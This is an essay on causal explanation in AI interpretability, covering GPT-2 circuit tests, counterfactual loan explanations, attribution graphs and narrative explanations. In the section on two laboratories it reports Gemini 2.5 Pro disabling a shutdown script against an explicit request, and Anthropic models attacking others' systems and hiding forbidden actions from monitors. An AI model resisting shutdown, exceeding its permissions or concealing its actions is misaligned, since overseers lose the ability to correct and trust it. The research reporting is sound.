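The explanation covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the model's other main components, its MLP layers, running while they tested it. In a separate test, they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, and the model could no longer do the task.

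### Later tests of the circuit

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test with small changes, such as patching connections instead of whole heads, or using activations from one other sentence instead of an average. Some versions gave results below 0%, which means the circuit scored the wrong name higher, and others gave results above 100%. Even with the original method, scores varied widely between sentences, so the circuit and the model can differ on many sentences despite an average of 87%. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found that the circuit's outputs were very different from the model's on some inputs from the original task, including sentences with a romantic context.

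Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include the parts that compute it. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only needs the parts that choose between the names. Both tests are legitimate, but a score such as "87% faithful" means little unless the researchers describe the ablation.

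The circuit can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested sentences that mention both names twice. Dropping every repeated name would leave no answer, so the three-step account predicts failure. The model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time, with an average lead of 2.12. The circuit's lead was 2.72, larger than that of the model it was supposed to explain. When "Mary" appeared three times, the model's lead fell to 1.23, while the circuit's rose to 3.17.

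Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. Ablating everything outside the circuit had cut the paths that carried information about the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repeats. Those heads could then detect only "John" as repeated, so the ablation led the circuit to the right answer. But some of their results support the original work. The new circuits they found for these sentences used all the same heads and only added some connections.

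Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as GPT-2. With the ablated heads set to average values, the circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5% of the sentences GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2% of those GPT-2 got wrong. In most of the remaining errors, the circuit that was supposed to explain GPT-2 chose the right name.

Zhang and colleagues found part of the cause outside the circuit. They searched for omitted heads that affected the errors, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. On new sentences, this raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit therefore explains well how GPT-2 usually gets these sentences right, but poorly why it sometimes fails. People often ask for an explanation because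 they suspect a mistake, and a circuit that reproduces only successes may not explain it.

### "You would have been approved if…"

Someone affected by a decision can often use a causal claim that refers only to the model's inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who is refused a loan and told, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

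A counterfactual explanation names some features and their values, and gives other values that would have changed the output if the remaining features had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues look for the "closest possible world", the smallest change that produces the desired result. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. A lender can provide these explanations without revealing how its model works, and anyone who can run the model can check them.

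The model would approve a loan applicant with none of the three features if the applicant had either a steady job or a home, and these two changes are equally small. Mentioning only the home would be true but useless to someone who could find a job but can't afford a house. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving several counterfactuals and considering which features the person can change.

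Deciding which change is smallest can be difficult. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features have different scales, which can rarely be converted into one another. Suppose a lender would approve an applicant who earned £5,000 more or who had spent two more years in the same job. To say which change is smaller, someone must decide how much extra income is equivalent to an extra year in the job. The lender makes this choice, and it can determine which explanation the applicant hears.

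A counterfactual also shows only part of the model's rule. "You would have been approved with a steady job" doesn't show that having a home would also have led to approval, or what the model would decide about anyone else. It shows what the applicant could have changed, but someone auditing the model needs to know more.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

A causal claim can be true of a model but false about the world. Wachter and colleagues stress that counterfactual explanations describe only the beliefs behind a decision, which need not match reality. They mention someone who believes that Capricorns are more trustworthy. This person might trust you less if you weren't a Capricorn, even though your birthday doesn't affect how trustworthy you are.

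The loan model can be wrong in the same way. Suppose people with savings tend to own homes and repay their loans, but owning a home has no effect on repayment. A refused applicant persuades a relative to put a house in the applicant's name. H changes from 0 to 1, and the model approves the loan. The applicant has no more savings than before and is no more likely to repay. If many applicants did this, home ownership would predict repayment less accurately.

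Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed algorithms that generate counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They found that these algorithms generally have no basis in a formal theory of causality, and concluded that the major ones give people spurious correlations instead of causes. That conclusion is too strong for claims about the model itself, because running the model on the changed input shows whether the output changes. But it is a serious warning for anyone who uses a counterfactual as advice, because whether the advice works depends on how features affect each other outside the model.

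"A home would get you the loan" can be any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Changing H from 0 to 1 turns this refusal into an approval. | Run the model on the changed input. |
| If the applicant bought a home, the bank would approve the loan. | Find out what else the purchase would change, and whether the bank will still use the same model. |
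| If the applicant bought a home, repayment would become likelier. | Study what makes borrowers repay. |

A counterfactual explanation is defined as holding all other features constant, but in practice changing one feature often changes others. Buying a home, for example, might use up the applicant's savings. The loan model doesn't use savings as an input, but a model that did might reject the applicant after the purchase, even though changing only H in the input would have produced an approval.

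The claim about repayment is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe the same borrower both with and without a home. Researchers can compare different borrowers, but Khademi and Honavar explain that this normally requires assuming that no unobserved factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Savings would be such a factor if the bank didn't record them, and researchers can't rule out such factors from observational data alone.

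## Why is a causal account of a large model hard to achieve?

A model approved a loan for an applicant with a steady job, a home and an affluent postcode. It still approves the loan if we remove only the job or only the home, because either one is enough. Someone who removed one feature at a time would conclude that neither caused the approval, but the model refuses the loan when we remove both.

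Experiments on a large network have the same problem, but with thousands of components instead of two features. The results can fit several causal accounts and give researchers no way to choose among them. Even when researchers find a correct account, it may be too long for anyone to read.

### When either cause would be enough

An outcome is overdetermined when each of several causes would have produced it on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats overdetermination as the main weakness of causal methods, because large networks contain many redundant routes from input to output.

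Whether a test finds the causes can depend on where it starts:

| Starting applicant | Change | New value of h | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and home | Remove the job | 1 | Approve |
| Job and home | Remove the home | 1 | Approve |
| Job and home | Remove both | 0 | Refuse |
| Neither | Add a job | 1 | Approve |
| Neither | Add a home | 1 | Approve |

Removing features one at a time finds no cause, while adding them one at a time finds two. Both results are correct, because removal tests whether each feature was necessary for this applicant and addition tests whether it was sufficient.

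Testing combinations solves the problem for two features, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 144 ways to remove one head, 10,296 ways to remove two and 487,344 ways to remove three. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, and researchers can test only a tiny share.

Some redundancy is also invisible until part of the model stops working. In the loan model, the home adds 1 to h whether or not the applicant has a job, so its contribution is visible in the normal calculation. The backup heads in GPT-2's circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" are harder to spot because they take over only when the main copying heads are missing.

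McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) called this kind of compensation *The Hydra Effect*, after the mythical monster that regrew its heads. They removed attention layers from a language model with 7 billion weights while it recalled facts, and measured how later layers' contributions to the answer changed. Another attention layer often compensated for part of the missing contribution. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have led it to develop backups. An ablation therefore measures a component's effect after the rest of the network has compensated, which can be much smaller than its contribution in the intact network.

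A language model's recall of a fact also seems to have many causes at the level of single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still make sense of them, but almost none of them could correctly be described as storing the fact.

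### A patch that opens another path

Redundant paths can hide a real cause or make something look like a cause when the network doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines patches that replace only part of a layer's activations, such as the part along one direction. Researchers use these patches to find where a network stores a piece of information.

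A network with three hidden units shows what can go wrong. For an input x, the units compute

a = x, b = 0, c = x,

and the output is 2b + c. The output always equals x, and it gets there through c. Nothing later reads a, and b is always 0.

Now suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores x in the average of a and b, and swaps that average between two runs while keeping the difference between the units fixed:

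1. With x = 1, the units are a = 1 and b = 0, so their average is 0.5 and their difference is 1.
2. With x = 5, the average is 2.5.
3. Putting 2.5 into the first run, with the difference still 1, gives a = 3 and b = 2.
4. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch works by activating b, which normally does nothing, while the real path through c still carries the old value of 1. Because the patched network behaves exactly as if x had been 5, the average of a and b misleadingly looks like the place where the network stores x.

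Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in GPT-2's choice between two names and in a model's recall of facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

Both sides accept that such a patch controls the output, but they disagree about whether it identifies the mechanism the network uses without intervention. In the small example, a further test settles this. Setting a and b to 0 leaves the output unchanged, while setting c to 0 makes the output 0 for every input. The first result alone wouldn't have been enough, because removing a component that has a working backup can also leave the output unchanged.

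### Five accounts of one unit

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out. Often the evidence only narrows the choice to a group of explanations that no available test can tell apart, which Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

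For the loan model's hidden unit we can list the whole class. Suppose we may only swap the unit's activation between applicants and read the decision. The swaps show that the unit separates applicants who have neither a job nor a home from everybody else. They don't show whether it also separates the remaining three combinations, which are a job alone, a home alone, and both. Three things can form groups in five ways, so five accounts pass all 16 swaps:

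| What the unit supposedly records | Does h agree? |
|---|---|
| Whether the applicant has at least one of the two | Yes, though h also distinguishes 1 from 2 |
| How many of the two the applicant has | Yes, exactly |
| "Job" if there is one, otherwise "home" or "nothing" | No |
| "Home" if there is one, otherwise "job" or "nothing" | No |
| Which of the two the applicant has | No |

The last three accounts are false because they require the unit to respond differently to a job and a home, but h is 1 in both cases. Reading the value of h is enough to rule them out.

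The first two accounts are compatible, since we can work out from a count whether there is anything to count. An intervention can show that the unit records more than whether the applicant has at least one of a job and a home. If we subtract 1 from h, the model still approves an applicant with both but refuses one with only a job. A unit that recorded only whether the applicant had at least one would be in the same state for both people, so the subtraction should have had the same effect.

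Differences in detail between the surviving accounts do little harm, but contradictions, such as the one between the third and fourth accounts about an applicant with both, do much more.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) made lists of this kind for small neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their networks computed logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and were small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers first looked for circuits that reproduced the behaviour and then asked what each circuit might be computing. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could be interpreted as several different series of logical steps. The researchers then started from candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched them in swap tests. Several algorithms matched, and one algorithm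 could match several different parts.

Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a large language model, so we don't know how many rival accounts one would have. But researchers have the best chance of finding a unique account in small networks, and they often did not find one there. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive studies have also found many incompatible explanations for random networks.

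### Causal models that fit random networks

The swap tests compare a network with a simpler causal model, so they need a map from the network's activations to the model's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if this map can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations at each layer, so no information is lost.

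Suppose a unit stores only each applicant's case number. With a long enough lookup table, someone could translate every case number into "has a job" or "has no job" and claim that the unit records employment, even though all the knowledge about jobs is in the table. A sufficiently flexible map from a model's activations to the variables in a causal account works the same way. It can also translate in the other direction, matching each value of a variable to whichever activations happen to produce the right output.

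Sutter and colleagues tried this on language models with random weights, using the same task of choosing between two names. These models can't do the task, yet the causal model and the network agreed on 100% of the swaps.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which look for variables along straight directions in the activations. This restriction makes an accidental match much less likely. But it assumes that networks store their variables along straight directions, and causal abstraction gives no reason to believe this. Linear maps would miss a variable stored in a more complicated way. If researchers allow more complicated maps, they need a principle for deciding how complicated a map can be, and Sutter and colleagues find none. A perfect score on swap tests is therefore informative only if the map is simple, or if the same kind of map fails on a random network.

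### Ways to narrow the choice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies for different causes of ambiguity. When a network has redundant causes, researchers should ask richer questions about it, usually with more targeted interventions, such as removing the job and the home together or subtracting 1 from h. When many explanations fit the same data, researchers should restrict which ones they allow, for instance to linear maps or the smallest circuits.

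Limiting the candidates can leave a single answer that is wrong. If we had only the swap results and always chose the simplest account, we would say that the loan model's unit records whether the applicant has at least one of the two. That would fairly summarize the unit's effect on the decision but misdescribe what the unit computes. A preference for simplicity works best when researchers state it, so that readers know which part of the conclusion came from the preference and which from the experiment.

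Sometimes the remedy is better data. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts that vary, although not their order or scale. But if every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, the method can't separate the two. The bank has the same problem with homes and postcodes, and solves it by running the model on a made-up applicant. For a language model, someone has to write texts in which only the sentiment changes.

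No set of tests will settle every question, so researchers also need to say what remains open. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that they state three things in advance: which causal questions the explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how they will score its answers. For the loan model's unit, the questions are the 16 swaps, the permitted forms are groupings of applicants, and the score is the share of correct decisions. Five accounts tie for the highest score, so an honest report would give what they share, which is that the unit separates applicants with neither a job nor a home from the rest.

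Reporting only one of the five accounts would cause problems later, because accounts that agree on the tested cases can disagree about new ones, and a small change in method can lead another team to a different account. Considering more explanations also raises the risk of a false discovery. Two teams can therefore reach contradictory accounts of a network without either making a mistake in its experiments.

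### How an attribution graph is built

Even a unique account can be too long. The loan model's complete causal account takes one line. Nobody has written one for a large language model, but attribution graphs, the method behind the explanation of the "DAG" acronym, give an idea of how long it might be. Ameisen and colleagues build them roughly as follows:

1. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the model's MLP layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what the layers compute instead of copying their activations. Each of its internal features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
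2. They run the original model on a prompt and fix the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others.
3. They add correction terms wherever the stand-in differs from the original, so that the combined system gives exactly the same output for this prompt.
4. With the attention fixed, the direct effect of one internal feature on another is simple to calculate. It is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them.
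5. They draw the active features, the tokens, the corrections and the possible outputs as points, and the direct effects as arrows.
6. They prune the points and arrows that contribute little to the output. They then group similar features by hand and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

Even for a short prompt, the unpruned graph is far too large to read. In Ameisen and colleagues' work, pruning typically removed about nine tenths of the points and lowered the share of the behaviour that the graph explained by about 20%.

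The graph is incomplete even before pruning. It shows that information moved from one token to another but not why the attention heads moved it, because the attention pattern was fixed in advance. The correction terms contribute to the output but are unexplained. Inactive features don't appear, although their inactivity may be the reason for an answer. Without the corrections, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

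The missing attention matters for a sentence about Mary and John, where the task is almost entirely to choose which name to attend to. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes a way to fill this gap in GPT-2. One transcoder learns features for the information relevant to each token, and another learns features for the information each token provides. Together they reproduce the attention pattern, using about 10 to 20 features per token. This makes the explanation more complete but also longer, because it now has to include what causes the model to attend to each token.

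The success rate was modest in larger models too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Working time is less of an obstacle now that AI agents can do much of the drawing and checking of graphs, but an agent can't shorten the explanation without leaving something out.

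### Two laboratories change course

Researchers disagree about whether these difficulties are temporary. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. The team didn't rule out achieving it with more time and money, but had noticed that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding.

The team's own work on sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. They had spent much of 2024 on the method, and judged progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced activations with few internal features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a given improvement meant for understanding. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected a probe based on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders were useful, however, for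 discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

The team now prefers to start with a problem and try the simplest method first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, was solving a series of mathematics problems on a computer when it learned that the computer would shut down before the work was finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown, which looked like an attempt to protect itself. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

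This causal finding shows that the unclear instruction was necessary for the behaviour in that setting. It concerns only the input and needed no account of the network's internal processes. Several such processes could have led to the same result, and "the model was confused" describes only one of them. A developer can write better instructions without knowing which one occurred, but would need to know in order to predict how the model would act when two clear instructions conflict.

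Critics fear that the pragmatic approach will produce tools but no understanding. One reader asked the DeepMind team whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who study a network's insides do extra work, and then have to compete on practical tasks with methods that never look inside. The work that survives is whatever performs best on those tasks, which may not be the work that explains most. The DeepMind team accepts part of this criticism. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do, but the team agrees that some of the field should keep doing it.

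Anthropic's team moved in a similar direction a year later. Lindsey gives several reasons for turning away from a full account of mechanisms, and most of them concern urgency. Anthropic's models have behaved badly in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators can't wait for a complete theory of the network to find the causes. The models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, so monitors that only read text may miss more.

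These reasons explain why a company would change its priorities, without showing that a complete account is impossible. Both teams still ask causal questions, but narrower ones about a single behaviour or incident, and they accept answers that leave most of the network unexplained.

### Are networks more readable than researchers thought?

Cammarata published his case for optimism in October 2026, after DeepMind's announcement and before Anthropic's. He helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI, and for years he shared the field's pessimism. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to have several unrelated functions. The most famous, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, researchers would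 have to separate those concepts with something like a sparse autoencoder before they could study the network.

Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he says that the famous neuron responded to a V shape common to cars and cats. He retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were now easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things.

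He explains many of the remaining odd mixtures by how a neuron develops during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

Cammarata divides each neuron in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, into two halves, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

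Other work supports parts of this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from the same company, report that neurons are mostly inactive, that short descriptions fit them, and that the descriptions predict when they fire. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output, not only what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two questions with little in common, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", which is part of both answers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases the researchers sampled.

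*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Another critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

That figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because one can know what a neuron responds to without knowing what the network does with it. The loan model's unit is perfectly readable, yet one-at-a-time tests find no cause for the approval. Similarly, every neuron involved in recalling a fact could have a clear label even if the recall had dozens of redundant causes. Readable parts still make it much easier to state a causal hypothesis and choose what to test.

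A causal account of a large model would also be long. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons. Reading a one-sentence description of each, at ten seconds per description, would take more than two years of full-time work, and the list still wouldn't cover the connections between neurons.

A further objection is that testing a description on ordinary text gives little evidence about how a model behaves in unusual situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the research on neurons and cites its finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But that figure is an average over ordinary text, and mechanistic interpretability originally aimed, in part, to explain and even anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. A weak activation that hardly ever matters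 could matter in an unusual prompt, just as GPT-2's circuit for choosing names explained the model's successes far better than its errors.

### Training models that are easier to read

Researchers can make a network easier to explain by changing how they train it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do a simple task, such as closing a quotation in a program with the right kind of quotation mark. The resulting circuits often had neurons that stood for natural concepts and few enough connections for a person to follow.

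A sparse network can be explained more briefly, because a circuit with fewer connections takes fewer sentences to describe. It may also allow fewer rival accounts, though it can still contain two sufficient causes, as the loan model does.

At a given size, a model with fewer connections is easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models offer a better balance of the two, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while the largest language models have trillions of weights. Understanding a readable model also explains only that model's behavior. If a bank uses an ordinary network, a sparse one that makes similar decisions may reach them in a different way.

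*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends such research even though the method itself can't scale to the most capable models. An interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, would teach researchers a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2. They might also find patterns that recur in larger networks, which would make searching those networks more efficient. The essay concedes that a full understanding of neural networks might not be possible, and treats the attempt as a major risk that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

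## What makes an explanation a coherent narrative?

Few people could understand a large network's decision by reading the thousands of internal causes that researchers can list. People usually explain an event by telling how it came about. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that drives into a wall. A list of causes might include debris on the camera, a speed sign, a speed of 50 km/h and a bump in the road. The story is that the debris made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car went too fast, veered off the road at the bump and hit the wall.

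The story puts the causes in order, describes how one led to another, leaves out what didn't matter and ends with the crash. These additions make the causes easier to follow, but they are also claims that can be wrong even if every item on the list is true. Perhaps the bump would have thrown the car off the road at 20 km/h too, and someone would have to drive over it at that speed to find out.

### When does a story explain?

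Hempel accepted that a story of what led up to an event can explain it, but only if the earlier events are causally relevant. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) quotes Salmon's version of this condition, that reciting "just any set of preceding occurrences" may explain nothing. The condition rules out any story in which the loan applicant gets approval by moving to an affluent area, because the loan model does not use the postcode.

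A story can feel complete without meeting Hempel's condition. Aristotle tells of a man who murdered Mitys and later died when a statue of Mitys fell on him. The murder didn't make the statue fall, yet the death seems a fitting end. *Narrative Explanation* (Velleman, 2003) argues that a story leads its audience through a familiar sequence of emotions to a resolution. Once people have settled how they feel about the events, they can mistakenly believe they understand why the events happened. A story of missed payments, lost jobs and a final refusal follows the familiar pattern of a downfall, so it can satisfy a reader even if the model used neither the payments nor the jobs.

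Other philosophers give stories a larger role in understanding. *Understanding Narratives and Narrative Understanding* holds that stories explain because they have conclusions, which show how things happened and why they matter. Siegel argues in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* that a scientist can have a model that passes Woodward's intervention test and still not understand the phenomenon. This is compatible with Velleman's warning, since people may need a story to understand something even though their satisfaction with the story isn't evidence that it is true.

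Stories are also hard to check. We can test whether a deduction is valid by looking at its form, but stories have no standard form. Roth (2017) describes the resulting worry that nobody can identify, let alone assess, what connects a story to the event it is meant to explain.

### Coherence as a test

In 1989, the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed a theory of what makes a set of statements coherent. Two statements cohere if one helps to explain the other, and conflict if they contradict each other. Statements that report observations have some credibility of their own. An explanation that needs many assumptions coheres less strongly with what it explains. Thagard wrote a computer program that links coherent statements positively and conflicting ones negatively, then adjusts the strength of each statement until the strengths stop changing. He applied it to scientific disputes and murder trials.

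How coherent an explanation is depends on the available evidence. The mistaken postcode rule coheres with the bank's records as well as the true rule does, so we can't use coherence to choose between them until someone tests the model on an applicant whose home and postcode don't match.

### How jurors use stories

Much of the evidence on how people use stories to make decisions comes from research on juries. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, asked people from jury pools to reach individual verdicts. They concluded that jurors first turn the evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that fits it best. In their theory, jurors trust a story more if it covers most of the evidence, contains no contradictions or gaps, and fits what they know of the world, and if no other story is equally good.

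Jurors also add to the evidence. When they described their reasoning, about 45% of the events they mentioned were not in the testimony. They had inferred actions, goals and states of mind that filled the gaps.

In 1988 the two psychologists published an experiment on how the arrangement of evidence affects verdicts. They had 130 students listen to a recorded murder trial and decide whether the defendant was guilty. Each side's evidence followed either the order of the events or the order in which witnesses had testified. The evidence itself was always the same. These were the shares of guilty verdicts:

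| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The students voted more often for the side whose story was easier to build. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% voted guilty, compared with 31% when only the defence's was.

OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) describes another experiment from the same paper, in which participants were given a surprise memory test. They were more likely to say they recognised statements that fitted the story behind their own verdict, even some that had never been part of the evidence.

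Stetson University's *ORDER AS A FORM OF PERSUASION* (2022) reports later experiments in which Engel and colleagues tested whether the evidence that comes first determines the story and, through it, the verdict, and found that it did not.

Applying these findings to AI requires care. A juror who fills a gap by inferring a motive may well be right, because a trial concerns human actions, but a reader who does the same with a loan model will be wrong, because the model has no motives. In a study cited by Jacovi and colleagues, even computer science students attributed human-like thinking to AI systems after reading explanations of them, especially those in ordinary language.

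### Measuring narrative quality

Cedro and Martens want explanations of AI models to be narratives instead of lists of features. Drawing on linguistics and the social sciences, they identify four properties of narratives: continuous structure, cause and effect, fluency and a varied vocabulary. They also propose seven metrics that a computer can calculate without human readers.

The metrics use perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 15 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely tokens each time. To test whether the order of the sentences matters, Cedro and Martens shuffle them and calculate

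(perplexity after shuffling − original perplexity) / original perplexity.

Shuffling one narrative raised its perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, which gives a score of 0.52. Shuffling a list of the same features raised its perplexity from 4.65 to 6.49, which gives a score of 0.40. The narrative should have the higher score if each of its sentences builds on the one before.

Five other metrics measure how quickly a text becomes predictable as the language model reads more of it. Cedro and Martens calculate the perplexity of the first sentence, then of the first two, and so on, and fit the curve

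y(x) = A·rˣ + C,

where x is the number of sentences. A small r means that perplexity falls quickly. Since repetition also makes a text predictable, they divide r by the square of some measure of good style. In the table, P is the perplexity of the whole text and D is the share of its two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Property | Formula | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous structure | Relative rise in P after shuffling | Higher |
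| Continuous structure | r / D² | Lower |
| Continuous structure | r / (share of connecting words)² | Lower |
| Cause and effect | r / (share of causal phrases)² | Lower |
| Fluency | D² / ln P | Higher |
| Varied vocabulary | r / (share of different words)² | Lower |
| Varied vocabulary | r / (share of verbs)² | Lower |

Cedro and Martens compared seven ways of turning SHAP scores into text, using 30 cases from each of six datasets, which covered reoffending, credit, strokes, diabetes, football and school results. Two versions of XAIstories, which asks a language model for a story, had the best average ranks. TalkToModel, which fills in a fixed template, and the original version of Explingo, which imitates short handwritten examples, had the worst. Adding explicit rules for writing narratives changed Explingo's output but made no significant difference to XAIstories, whose instructions already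 asked for a narrative.

The ranking partly reflects the researchers' decision to count each missing score as last place. TalkToModel and the original Explingo wrote a single sentence per case, so six of the seven metrics could not apply. When the researchers split TalkToModel's template into several sentences, the stories didn't always do better on the shuffling metric. On the stroke data, the template scored 0.24 and XAIstories 0.22.

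The metrics also measure style more than explanation. Cedro and Martens wrote a meaningless text, with sentences such as "Thus, the model works, and the final decision stands," to show that older metrics are easy to fool. But the figures they report for it, a D of 0.94 and a perplexity of 17.37, give it a score of 0.31 on their own fluency metric, the same as the real narrative. The meaningless text is also full of words such as "therefore" and "consequently", which raise the causal metric's score whether or not they connect a cause to an effect.

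### A credit decision, told as a story

Cedro and Martens illustrate their ideal with a model that predicts whether an applicant is a good or bad credit risk. The applicant is a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants to borrow €3,632 for a car. Her five main scores, where a positive number means towards bad risk, are:

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Amount of the loan | +0.13 |
| Age | −0.12 |
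| Renting | −0.04 |
| Purpose of the loan | −0.03 |
| Sex | −0.03 |

They add up to −0.09, and the model predicts good risk. The narrative reads like a record of someone changing their mind. In it, the model "starts by looking at" the amount, which pushes it towards bad risk. Her age then moves the assessment back towards good risk, renting moves it further, and the remaining features complete the change.

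The scores support only some of this:

| Wording | Support in the scores |
|---|---|
| The model "starts by looking at" the amount. | None. The scores contain no order in time. |
| The amount pushes towards bad risk "on its own". | Only the direction. A SHAP score averages a feature's effect over many combinations with other features. |
| Age is the "strongest counterweight". | Full. It has the largest negative score. |
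| Renting helps by "building on that shift". | Only the direction. Nothing shows that renting acted after age. |
| The other features "outweigh" the amount. | Full. They total −0.22, against +0.13. |
| The model "therefore" predicts good risk. | Partial. The prediction also depends on the baseline and the features not listed. |

The invented order probably comes from the list, which puts the largest score first. The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply their own series of tests to the applicant's features, so any order in which the model used the features could differ from tree to tree.

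The "therefore" depends on the model's average estimate, which the example doesn't give. Suppose the model predicts bad risk when its estimate is above 0.5, and the features not listed cancel out. If the average estimate is 0.50, the five scores lower this applicant's estimate to 0.41, and the model predicts good risk. If the average is 0.62, the same scores lower her estimate to 0.53, and the model predicts bad risk.

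The narrative also doesn't explain why being 22 should help. Many readers would expect a lender to prefer someone older, so this is the most surprising fact in the case. The scores alone show only that her age lowered the estimate. Someone could investigate further by running the model on the same applicant at 30 and at 45.

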